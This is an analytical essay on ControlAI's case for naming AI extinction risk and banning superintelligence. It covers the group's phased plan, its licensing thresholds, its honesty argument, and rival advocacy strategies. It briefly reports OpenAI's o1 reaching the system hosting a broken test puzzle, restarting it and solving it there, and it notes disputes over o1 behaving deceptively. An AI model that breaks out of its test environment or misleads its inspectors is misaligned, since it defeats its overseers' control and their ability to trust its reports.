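# Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy's case for naming extinction risk in AI policy advocacy

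## Who is making the case and what they want prohibited

Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers in Britain, the United States and Canada. Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI company in London, and by 2026 had become ControlAI's US director. Both think that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that people who believe this should say so plainly to politicians and the public. Many others who worry about AI fear that talk of extinction sounds outlandish, so they lead with technical standards, nearer harms or modest regulation.

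### The people and their two organisations

Leahy came to the subject by building language models. In 2020 he helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained and released open models in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2022 he founded Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour and Sid Black to work on making AI controllable. Miotti led policy work at Conjecture before starting ControlAI in October 2023.

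The two groups have continued to write and speak together. On the blog dw2, the futurist David Wood (2024) described a webinar on two of their documents. The panel included Miotti, lead author of ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path*, and Chris Scammell, Conjecture's chief operating officer and a principal author of *The Compendium*, a long essay on extinction risk. The fullest account of ControlAI's strategy, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, is by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour and lists Leahy as US director. The case therefore comes from a small circle of colleagues, so their agreement adds little independent support.

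ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby freely (ControlAI, *About Us*).

ControlAI initially worked on a wider range of issues. Between its founding and the middle of 2024 it ran three campaigns in quick succession, one of them against deepfakes, the realistic fake images and recordings that people make with AI. It also made recommendations for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and criticised the draft EU AI Act, according to its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House. Miotti and colleagues still think deepfakes need legislation, but since the end of 2024 they have campaigned only on extinction, although ControlAI still belonged to a coalition against deepfakes in March 2025. They expect any government that considers a ban to come under heavy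 pressure to settle for half-measures, and they doubt that a vague dislike of AI would withstand that pressure. They cite the environmental movement as a warning, because they think it grew famous but became so unfocused that it ended up opposing nuclear power. ControlAI now counts it as a failure if staff spend time promoting job loss or autonomous weapons as issues.

### Why they expect extinction, and whom they cite

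In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an October 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti begins the argument with how developers build modern AI. They run an optimisation process that adjusts a large language model until its outputs score well, rather than writing it line by line, and they discover afterwards what it can do. Training on human feedback rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, but it reveals little about what the model has learned; Miotti compares it to handling an animal one does not understand with candy and a stick. So nobody can be confident that the model will behave the same way in a new setting. Meanwhile, companies are building agents that act on their own and using AI to develop better AI, which could produce new generations faster than people can check them. The argument ends with a system more capable than all of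 humanity, with aims that nobody can verify and no reliable way to stop it. Miotti calls extinction the default outcome, while granting that some people are sceptical. Losing control of an AI does not by itself mean that everyone dies, and this last step is the least developed part of the argument. In the interview, Miotti supports it mainly by citing warnings from Nobel laureates and company heads.

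The CAIS statement is the most useful of those warnings for the campaign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Campaigners can use it to show lawmakers that the people building the technology have signed a warning about its danger. Miotti and colleagues credit it with creating common knowledge, meaning that people know something and also know that others know it. ControlAI asks British lawmakers to support a short text that begins by referring to the statement.

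Miotti and Leahy also think the signed statement is losing its influence. In more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of the people they met had never heard of it. They found that a single past signature carries little weight with politicians, who would expect someone who feared the end of humanity to keep saying so.

A larger difficulty is that the signatories endorsed making the risk a priority, not a ban, and several of them run companies that are racing to build the most powerful AI they can. Miotti and colleagues respond in a footnote that some experts have ideas for building superintelligence safely, but none of these ideas has broad support, whereas nearly everyone can agree that a superintelligence nobody builds will not kill us. That is true, but an expert can agree that not building it would be safe and still think this would mean giving up too much.

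### A Narrow Path

In October 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan with three phases. Phase 0 is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, Phase 1 to keep that ban from collapsing under international rivalry, and Phase 2 to develop powerful AI that stays under human control.

Miotti chose 20 years partly to discipline the drafting. A specific number let the drafters ask whether the whole package of measures would hold for that long, rather than whether each measure would help a little. The figure also allows for how slowly governments act. At the time, Miotti estimated that superintelligence might arrive in three to 15 years.

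Phase 0 is based on four prohibitions. ControlAI restated them in its 2025 submission to the White House and in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for its Direct Institutional Plan, a programme of briefing lawmakers one by one.

The first prohibition covers superintelligence, but its wording is broader than the name suggests. ControlAI would forbid AI systems that "surpass human intelligence in general tasks", a much lower threshold than AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. A lawmaker who agrees to this ban is therefore agreeing to stop AI at about the human level. ControlAI set the threshold this low deliberately. In the submission, it argued that even artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, would gravely endanger the world, because companies intend to hand AI research over to such systems and would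 then lose control of what came next.

The second prohibition, "no AIs improving AIs", targets that handover directly. The drafters coined the term "found systems" for AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand, so that the rule would not cover ordinary programming. It would stop one found system from improving another. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the rule would clearly prohibit GPT-4 from substantially helping to develop GPT-5, but would still allow a chip company to use AI to design chips or a laboratory to use it to transcribe meetings. Courts would settle the cases in between. Every large language model is a found system, so the exemption for hand-written code would not apply to any of them. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers, so the rule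 would have restricted existing practice from the start.

A third rule forbids AI that can break out of its environment. Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's testing of its model o1 in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a broken computer-security puzzle that could not be solved as set. The model gained access to the system hosting the puzzle, started a new copy of the environment and solved the puzzle there. It never left the server, and people dispute whether this counts as a breakout. This is one reason Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide such questions. Under ControlAI's wording, a regulator could also forbid access that the developer has authorised if it judged the access too broad to be safe. That would let it regulate AI agents that users give access to their email, files and accounts.

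The last of the four prohibitions covers "unbounded" AI, a term Miotti admits is arcane. Engineers can state what load a bridge will bear before anyone builds it. Miotti similarly wants AI developers to show in advance, in what engineers call a safety case, that a system will not have or use a given dangerous capability. This is easy for a program trained only to spot cancer in scans, and fairly easy for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, though a developer might do it by proving that the training data contained no chemistry, or by learning to read the model's internal workings well enough to rule the capability out. The burden of proof would lie with the developer, and many current models could not meet the standard.

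Alongside the prohibitions ControlAI proposes three licences, which a national regulator would issue:

- A **training licence** for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above that line. Applicants would have to file plans for managing risks, including how to shut the system down.
- A **compute licence** for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly the capacity of a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are, so that nobody could rent the means for a secret training run.
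- An **application licence** for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. This would prevent a developer from winning approval for one narrow use and then upgrading the model or putting it to another.

A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to complete 10²⁵ operations, so an operator small enough to avoid the compute licence could reach the training threshold only very slowly. Miotti also wants to cap the total computing power of each data centre to lengthen the "breakout time", a term he borrows from nuclear arms control, where it means how long a cheating state would need to build a bomb.

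Developers who broke the prohibitions would face severe penalties. The regulator could withdraw their licences, delete their systems and pursue them under criminal law.

Phase 1 would make these rules international. Miotti models it on the control of nuclear weapons, because advanced AI depends on specialised chips much as a bomb depends on uranium, and only a handful of companies make those chips. An international commission, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor computing power and check that each country enforces the rules. At first it could rely on inspectors and data centres' heavy electricity use, and later on chips that can verify whether a training run has a licence. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do research too dangerous for private companies and share the proven results with member states.

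Miotti cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, the ban on human cloning and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that countries can agree on such restrictions. The convention is a poor precedent for a treaty that depends on verification, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it.

In Phase 2, researchers would build what Miotti calls a science of intelligence, beginning with measurement. Scientists had no clear measure of temperature until a few centuries ago, and Miotti thinks they have no clear measure of intelligence today. One early measure would compare how AI systems and human remote workers perform the same jobs. If researchers could predict a system's capabilities before building it, governments could limit them with a margin of safety, as they do for power stations. The goal of Phase 2 is still AI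 that serves as a tool, which Miotti describes as transformative AI and expressly not superintelligence.

### Weak points in the design

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held a sprint in which participants looked for flaws in *A Narrow Path*. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces Apart's page for one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed all six Phase 0 policies. Giftson found some definitions vague, judged the rules on AI capabilities technically unsound and saw too few incentives for states to sign the treaty. Giftson proposed remedies including oversight that begins at chip manufacture and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but wrote that even with these, nobody could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. Sprint entries are written quickly, so this one deserves modest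 weight, but Apart's reviewer also highlighted the missing incentives.

Part of the trouble is that a country that joins starts to give up AI development in Phase 0, but the main reward, a share of what GUARD produces, comes in Phase 1. The host of the Future of Life Institute Podcast pressed Miotti with the example of Nigeria, which might expect to grow faster outside the agreement and might doubt that it would ever receive the benefits, since the most valuable discoveries could also be the most dangerous. Miotti conceded that some results would go only to member governments and not into open use. The other inducement is fear, because a country that stays out still faces extinction if someone else builds superintelligence. That works only on governments that already believe in the danger, so the treaty depends on persuading them of it first.

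Measuring AI by computing power is another weakness of the scheme. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, and a limit on training does not capture the gains that models such as o1 make by computing for longer when someone uses them. Miotti accepts that this is a challenge but does not think it defeats the scheme, because the four prohibitions apply regardless of computing power and a model that outperformed remote workers would count as having crossed the threshold. Wood called the Phase 0 list as good a starting point as any, but warned that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly in systems that looked harmless, and that an AI might mislead its inspectors. Wood therefore wanted work on the science of intelligence to start urgently, alongside the ban. ControlAI makes that science the main part of its last phase, though regulators would need some of it on the first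 day to tell which systems surpass human intelligence.

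## The argument for saying extinction plainly

A treaty like the one in *A Narrow Path* needs governments that want it enough to give up money and military advantage. In their 2026 plan, Miotti and colleagues explain how they expect governments to reach that point. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Governments will bear the costs of a ban only if they feel pressure from many sides at once.
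2. The pressure has to be about extinction from superintelligence. A general unease about AI will produce half-measures.
3. What holds the pressure back is ignorance. Most people accept the danger readily once someone explains it, so advocates need to inform them more than persuade them.
4. People are ignorant because most of the experts who fear extinction have avoided saying so, or have said it in softened language.

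If these claims are right, advocates should tell as many voters and politicians as possible, plainly and repeatedly, that superintelligence could kill everyone and that the law should forbid it.

Miotti and colleagues call for pressure from many sides because of how they think governments decide. They think the executive-branch officials who negotiate on security rarely take a bold position on their own, and instead respond to what their colleagues and families talk about, the news, the legislature and what they think voters want. A ban would slow down general-purpose AI, and the countries championing it would have to reward or threaten the ones that refused. If only a small faction asks for this, Miotti and colleagues expect an "immune reaction" in which the government ignores the faction or drives it out. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about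 AI risk, gives their view some outside support. It cites political science research to argue that elites and institutions settle an issue when the public pays it little attention. In the United States, that would favour the technology industry.

### Honesty as a duty

The oldest part of the argument is moral. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused many of the researchers, funders and policy staff who work on AI safety of deceiving the public. They had met many people who privately thought that progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop but judged a stop politically impossible. These people campaigned for something milder and kept quiet about their own view, while taking care not to say anything false. Leahy and Alfour still call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

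Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company continues to build larger models but promises to pause if tests reveal dangers it cannot handle. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that promoted the idea, called it a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour complained that Amodei then used it to cast a moratorium as the extreme position, and that people repeatedly told them they were a minority even within AI safety. Many experts who stayed quiet blamed the Overton window, the range of opinions that people in politics treat as respectable. Leahy and Alfour replied, "YOU ARE the Overton window." In their view, every expert who stays quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak.

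Miotti and Leahy admit that people who speak out will lose influence at first. They also ask whether one should be honest even when honesty seems to raise the chance of disaster, and they answer yes. One of their arguments is therefore that candour is a duty, and if it is, it would remain one even if every ControlAI campaign failed. Their other argument is a prediction that candour also works better than caution, and it could turn out false.

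Many readers objected to the word "lying". One reader of Leahy and Alfour's post on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that they want $20. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation, a participant who had moved to Washington agreed that when people leave their beliefs unstated, they make it harder for everyone else to be honest, but thought it was inaccurate to call this lying or cowardice.

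A more serious doubt is whether the hidden belief was as common as Leahy and Alfour supposed. One commenter on their post offered some rough numbers for the chance of an AI catastrophe:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None of the below | 35% |
| US executive order pausing the scaling of models | 25% |
| Good regulator enforcing something like responsible scaling policies | 5% |
| Worldwide halt to all AI progress, including hardware, for at least ten years | 3% |

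Someone with these estimates gets nearly all the benefit from regulation and can campaign for it in good conscience. The accusation applies only to people who privately want a stop but let others think otherwise. Leahy and Alfour relied largely on private conversations, so it is hard to tell how many people did this.

### From the duty to a method

*The Compendium*, published in 2024, widened the accusation into an account of the whole field. It opens with "ideologically motivated" companies racing to build AI smarter than humans, with the big technology firms behind them and governments being drawn in. It also attacks the approach, popular among safety researchers, of testing each new model and regulating once the tests show a dangerous ability. It argues that people dispute such thresholds most fiercely just as a system crosses them, and then redefine "real AI" as something further off.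 One of its examples was the dispute over whether OpenAI's o1 had behaved deceptively. Some readers thought the essay misdescribed that dispute, because the critics were complaining that the testers had induced the behaviour. The writers agreed to check it again.

For citizens, *The Compendium* recommended civic action, communication and coordination. One sympathetic reader found this anticlimactic because the essay called AI the most important issue in the world and then suggested posting on Twitter and talking to friends. A member of the writing team replied that the team had cut a section on how such small acts would add up to preventing extinction, because they could not get it right in time.

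In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) takes credit for originating the Direct Institutional Plan and describes its four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets the public's attention with advertisements and politicians' attention with unsolicited emails. Its staff then brief each politician in person on superintelligence, the risk of extinction and the laws that might prevent it, and end by asking the politician to support the campaign statement in public. Later they make harder requests that depend on what the politician has the power to do, such as giving a speech in parliament or writing a newspaper article. Alfour thinks advocates should consider practical compromises only after all politicians have heard the message.

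Miotti and colleagues compare the process to a company's sales funnel. Each stage has a number, so they can give one to a recent graduate and tell them to increase it. They contrast this with successes that nobody can reliably repeat, such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They also expect the results to compound, because each lawmaker who supports the statement makes it safer for the next one to do so.

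Leahy put the message plainly to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying the most important thing was to "fully arrest the development of truly superintelligent, dangerous AI", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. ControlAI's written material is less exact. On the front page of its website, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI says that top experts consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The CAIS statement does not compare the size of the two risks. If ControlAI based its claim on that statement, the exaggeration is small, but Leahy and Alfour's broad definition of lying would cover it.

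### Ignorance or disbelief

Alfour says ControlAI skips persuasion because it is "literally the easiest step". People already care about staying alive. The evidence is that 112 of the 150 or more British lawmakers ControlAI had briefed by February 2026 supported its campaign.

One commenter on Alfour's post replied that attention and information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires people to accept the worldview behind it. The campaign statement is vague in this way. It mentions extinction only by citing what scientists and company heads have said, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI without mentioning a ban. A lawmaker could sign it and still think a ban absurd. Alfour replied that the aim is a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. That is sensible,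 but the later actions may require persuasion.

A lack of "awareness" can also mean either that people have never heard that AI might cause extinction, which a briefing can fix, or that they have heard it and do not believe it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by an ally of this approach, also blames low awareness, but adds that most of the people who shape AI policy do not believe the problem exists. The public may need persuading too. *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk performed worse than every other theme.

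Alfour attributes the experts' silence to what the post calls the Spectre, a pull within the AI safety community towards any project that avoids telling people about extinction. An investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team or test its models, and a policy specialist can work at a think tank that seldom mentions extinction to politicians. Alfour thinks each choice is defensible alone, but that together they form a pattern sustained by fear of seeming extreme and by close ties to the AI companies. This explanation is weak because any objection can be treated as another sign of the Spectre. Alfour tells readers whose first response is that the results come only from Britain, or that a signature is not a law, to ask themselves why they thought of that first. Alfour grants that both objections are fair but does not answer them in the post.

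There is better evidence that experts have softened their language. Altman once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator later asked whether he had meant jobs, Altman did not correct the senator and went on to discuss employment. Miotti and colleagues think such reticence is obviously why there is no international agreement, but commercial interest and rivalry between states are also plausible reasons. Their explanation also doesn't fully account for the CAIS statement, which was very plain and still failed to reach most lawmakers. They acknowledge in a footnote that coverage of such a statement soon fades unless a campaign sustains it. Repetition may therefore matter as much as plain wording.

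### Why only extinction

ControlAI also applies its focus on extinction when measuring its own work. It counts a lawmaker's speech or article only if it explicitly mentions extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. A speech on AI and unemployment does not count, however hostile it is to AI companies. Miotti and colleagues worry that staff would otherwise drift towards easier subjects and mistake a warm reception for progress. A politician worried about jobs might be content with retraining schemes, which would do nothing to stop the race to superintelligence.

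Miotti and Leahy use environmentalism as a warning. They argue that the movement lost its focus by taking in anyone with warm feelings about the environment and becoming entangled with anti-capitalist groups, which turned it against nuclear power, carbon capture and market-based measures. The history does not fit this account very well. Greenpeace began in 1971 as a protest against nuclear weapons tests, well before climate change became a popular cause, so its hostility to nuclear technology did not come from losing focus.

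Miotti also finds a hopeful precedent in environmental politics. His TIME article, *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), presents the damage to the ozone layer as an existential threat that ended because the world quickly came together. The ozone campaign supports the case for focus, since the 1987 treaty dealt with a narrow group of chemicals. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and much of the public's fear was of skin cancer, a far smaller harm than extinction.

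### Who would oppose a ban

Miotti and colleagues call their campaign an "asymmetric war" because almost nobody wants to die. On most big issues in American politics, two sides spend heavily to counter each other. Miotti and colleagues cite about $400 million spent on the abortion issue in 2024 and $220 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure about the employment status of app-based drivers. They expect hardly any opposition on extinction, since it would kill people of every party, class and country. They think this will also weaken the usual tactics of confusing the public and attacking opponents' characters. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) applied the same reasoning to states, arguing that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity.

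This is literally true, but it doesn't settle much. Nobody wanted lung cancer either, but tobacco regulation took decades because the companies fought over the evidence and the rules. Miotti discusses the tobacco comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. A person can want humanity to survive and still oppose a ban because they think the risk is tiny, that researchers can make superintelligence safe, or that a ban would fail and leave the field to a less careful country. The near-unanimity exists only among people who already accept that the risk is substantial and that a ban would work. Even people who accept the risk may not support a ban. One reader of Alfour's post found the arguments for catastrophe quite solid but was repelled by the control over hardware, software and possibly private life that a ban seemed to require.

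The British government's response to a proposed ban on superintelligence shows that people can reject a ban without favouring extinction. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban, and that the government answered that this was not the right approach.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the need for pressure from many sides. Governments need that pressure because a ban is expensive, and whoever would pay for it has a reason to resist. The lack of opposition that ControlAI finds in a first briefing will probably not last once a bill threatens someone's revenue.

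In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a TIME article of 23 September 2026, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals the danger without ending in catastrophe. The word "another" implies that such incidents have already happened. If so, the lack of a ban supports *The Compendium*'s view that people explain them away, and counts against the idea that people who learn of the danger will readily act on it.

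### The odds

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% on a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% on $500 million, though they say these figures come mostly from gut feeling. By their estimates, the first $50 million adds ten percentage points and the next $450 million adds twenty, so each dollar after the first $50 million adds less than a quarter as much on average.

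With $50 million, ControlAI would employ about 18 people to brief Congress, and it thinks they could meet every member within three to six months. It would match its British work in the rest of the G7 and spend about $16 million on advertising. Miotti and colleagues think that people must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. They cautiously estimate that each American adult would see the advertisements about three times if ControlAI spread them evenly, so they suggest concentrating on a tenth of adults, who would each see them about 30 times. Reaching a tenth of adults might be enough to worry some politicians, but the case Miotti and colleagues make requires awareness throughout society.

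Their estimate of the odds takes six main conditions into account:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
- Its cautious estimates, such as how many people an advertising dollar reaches, prove correct.
- The approach works at $50 million a year, and donors continue to pay if a treaty takes longer than a year.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
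- The governments championing a ban act on a correct understanding of the danger, and public debate does not distract them.
- The major powers, including the United States and China, decide that a ban serves their interests and try to enforce it globally. Failing that, the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the rest.

If these six conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 68% to give an overall chance of 10% (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.1), or about 82% to give 30%. At 50% each, the overall chance would be 1.6%. But the conditions affect each other. A campaign that had made extinction a leading issue in several countries would find it easier to raise money and win a treaty, which raises the overall chance.

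The six conditions are also not equally hard to meet. If each of the three about ControlAI itself had a 90% chance, the three about the wider world would each need a chance of about 52% to reach 10% overall, and about 74% to reach 30%. A 50% chance that China joins a ban or gives way to one seems generous, especially as ControlAI's method does not reach China. ControlAI concentrates on the G7 because they are the most powerful countries it feels confident it can influence democratically.

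A donor who thinks extinction is likely might consider even a 1 or 2% chance of success worth $50 million a year, provided the money would not do more good promoting a different message.

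## The case for other messages, and the replies

### Asking for less

Many people who share Miotti and Leahy's fear would rather fund requests that governments might soon grant. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy, argued for this in *RSPs are pauses done right* in October 2023. Hubinger thought engineers could already test reliably whether a model is able to do something dangerous, such as copying itself to other computers, but not yet whether it would do so. Under his plan, companies would begin with tests of ability and openly leave the harder tests to be added to their policies later. Governments would meanwhile turn the voluntary policies into law. Once models were strong enough to take over, the company building them would have to understand their inner workings well enough to rule out deception, or stop.

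Hubinger's reasons for starting small were partly political. American presidents tend to gain influence by winning votes in Congress, so an early success, even a weak one, should make the next easier. Governments also find it easy to regulate an industry when four in five companies have accepted a standard and the rest are ignoring it. And companies accept strict conditions more readily when these apply only to models they have not yet built. Hubinger welcomed pause campaigns for building public support but found their demand too vague to act on. He thought advocates could write their condition for ending a pause into a scaling policy, or a condition nobody could meet if they wanted a permanent stop.

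Ten days later Leahy and Alfour accused supporters of scaling policies of hiding their real beliefs. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, but he thought this would be costly and politically hard, and so would require clearer evidence of danger.

Hubinger's plan has fared badly. By early 2025, one reader reviewing the post saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies, and doubted that American regulation would follow even if they did. Hubinger answered that government action had always been the second step. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which no government had made binding. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made little sense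 to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This supports Leahy and Alfour's distrust of voluntary policies, but it supports their alternative less, since no government had banned superintelligence either. A person can also ask for modest measures and still speak plainly, as Hubinger did in September 2026 by publicly putting the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

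Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, raised a different worry in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. Leicht argued that nobody yet knows which policies will make AI safe, because the technology keeps changing, while a popular movement clings to its first demands. One of Leicht's examples of a demand that would already be unworkable is a training threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for ControlAI's training licence. Progress would also be hard to see, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

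Leicht's best evidence is the defeat in 2025 of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. 99 senators voted to strike it after right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon opposed it. Leicht thinks the anger impressed senators because it was genuine, and that they would have discounted it if AI safety donors had organised it. This is awkward for ControlAI's plan to advertise heavily, because a senator who learned that voters had seen the same paid message dozens of times might well discount their letters.

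Leicht also worries that radical advocates could harm the experts. Research on protest movements suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if people can tell them apart, and in AI safety the two groups often share donors. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Some of this criticism does not apply to ControlAI. Leicht complained that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as Britain's departure from the European Union, but ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence is one. The ban would not have to change whenever developers found a new way to train models, even if the accompanying licences did. Leicht and Miotti agree that there is a danger of supporters drifting to other causes.

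On credibility, Alfour appeals to experience in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, recalling that policy experts warned that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction and advised ControlAI to talk about "current issues" instead. More than a hundred lawmakers then backed its campaign. One reader replied that this was a fair answer to anyone who had recommended campaigning on deepfakes, but not to people who wanted more money for Britain's AI Security Institute and better tests of models. The reader had found one MP's speech on superintelligence, which relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Alfour's post treats such work as a way of avoiding the subject, but the MP used it to discuss superintelligence.

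Whether small measures are enough depends largely on how long governments have. In 2024, Miotti estimated three to 15 years. Small measures could build up into a capable regulator over 15 years, but are unlikely to in three.

### A slowdown instead of a ban

The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, asks for much more than a scaling policy but less than a ban. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* reported. Under the proposal, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would then take perhaps a decade, instead of a single year, to approach superintelligence. They would disclose everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. The proposal's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,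 and Thomas Larsen.

The dates are close to ControlAI's, since a 20-year ban adopted at the end of 2026 would last until 2046. But the AI Futures Project wants to use the time to prepare society for superintelligence, which it thinks people cannot prevent, while ControlAI would forbid companies to approach it at all. ControlAI's plan therefore suits people who doubt that researchers will learn to control such a system by 2040.

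A slowdown may be no easier to achieve. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* points out that the plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend what would help, even to an audience that probably would not listen. Leahy takes a similar view of honesty but makes a different request.

### Jobs, children and billionaires

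Advocates of a broad coalition think Miotti and Leahy have chosen the wrong grievance. Transformer's 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* begins with a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring out a crowd, but talk of extinction will not. McCoy thinks these concerns all stem from billionaires gathering enormous power with no guardrails. In McCoy's view superintelligence does too, so people who care about any of these issues could fight together. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly recommends going to unions, churches and town halls and using opposition to concentrated power as common ground.

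McCoy also doubts that a persuasive cause can match its opponents' money unless organised groups of voters join it. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. These figures are also evidence against Miotti and colleagues' expectation that hardly anyone will pay to oppose them.

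John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most but wants advocates to "take side roads" through whatever already worries people. A 2025 poll by Seismic supports his approach, since existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

Transformer also connects the message with violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack. The essay suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before a broad movement existed to turn fear into political action.

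One attack is weak evidence for that. Climate campaigners have warned the public of existential stakes for decades without provoking much violence, as the essay itself observes, though they also had a large movement to absorb people's anger. A broader message doesn't reliably keep people calm either. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, over a recording in which he called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the words. Many people who cheered the attack on Altman's house had no connection with AI safety but resented rich executives, and McCoy hopes to organise that resentment.

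Miotti and colleagues would reply that people recruited over jobs will settle for a law about jobs. Leicht, who also opposes their kind of campaign, similarly expects a populist coalition to drop extinction in favour of more popular causes. The groups in such a coalition may not stay united either. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, another Transformer article, found little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence.

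ControlAI itself once campaigned about a harm other than extinction, deepfakes. In the comments on Alfour's LessWrong post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called that campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour defended it, arguing that deepfakes make fraud and sexual abuse easier. Campaigners who publicize a harm other than the one they fear most will face this suspicion even when both harms are real.

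McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and the groups that take part will shape the law. If so, the choice of message depends on whether people who join over worries about jobs or children would later support a ban on superintelligence, which a poll ranking those worries cannot show.

### Extinction as the industry's story

Some critics reject the extinction claim itself. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", which set off a political scramble. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine Prospect, Philip Ball complains that journalists have hardly asked where such claims come from. He argues that the industry has set the terms of debate for years by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest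 of us cannot understand. By his account, such a warning is also a boast, since it implies that only a genius could make something so dangerous.

Companies do profit from the danger. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, also from Transformer, describes how tobacco firms denied that their product was harmful, whereas AI firms say theirs could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it first.

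The claim that extinction warnings are advertising does not explain ControlAI very well, since a ban would end the companies' main project. But the claim weakens some of ControlAI's evidence. Alfour shares the CAIS statement with lawmakers more than any other evidence, and if the company heads who signed it were advertising, their signatures prove little, though the warning could still be true. Geoffrey Hinton's signature is stronger evidence, because he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

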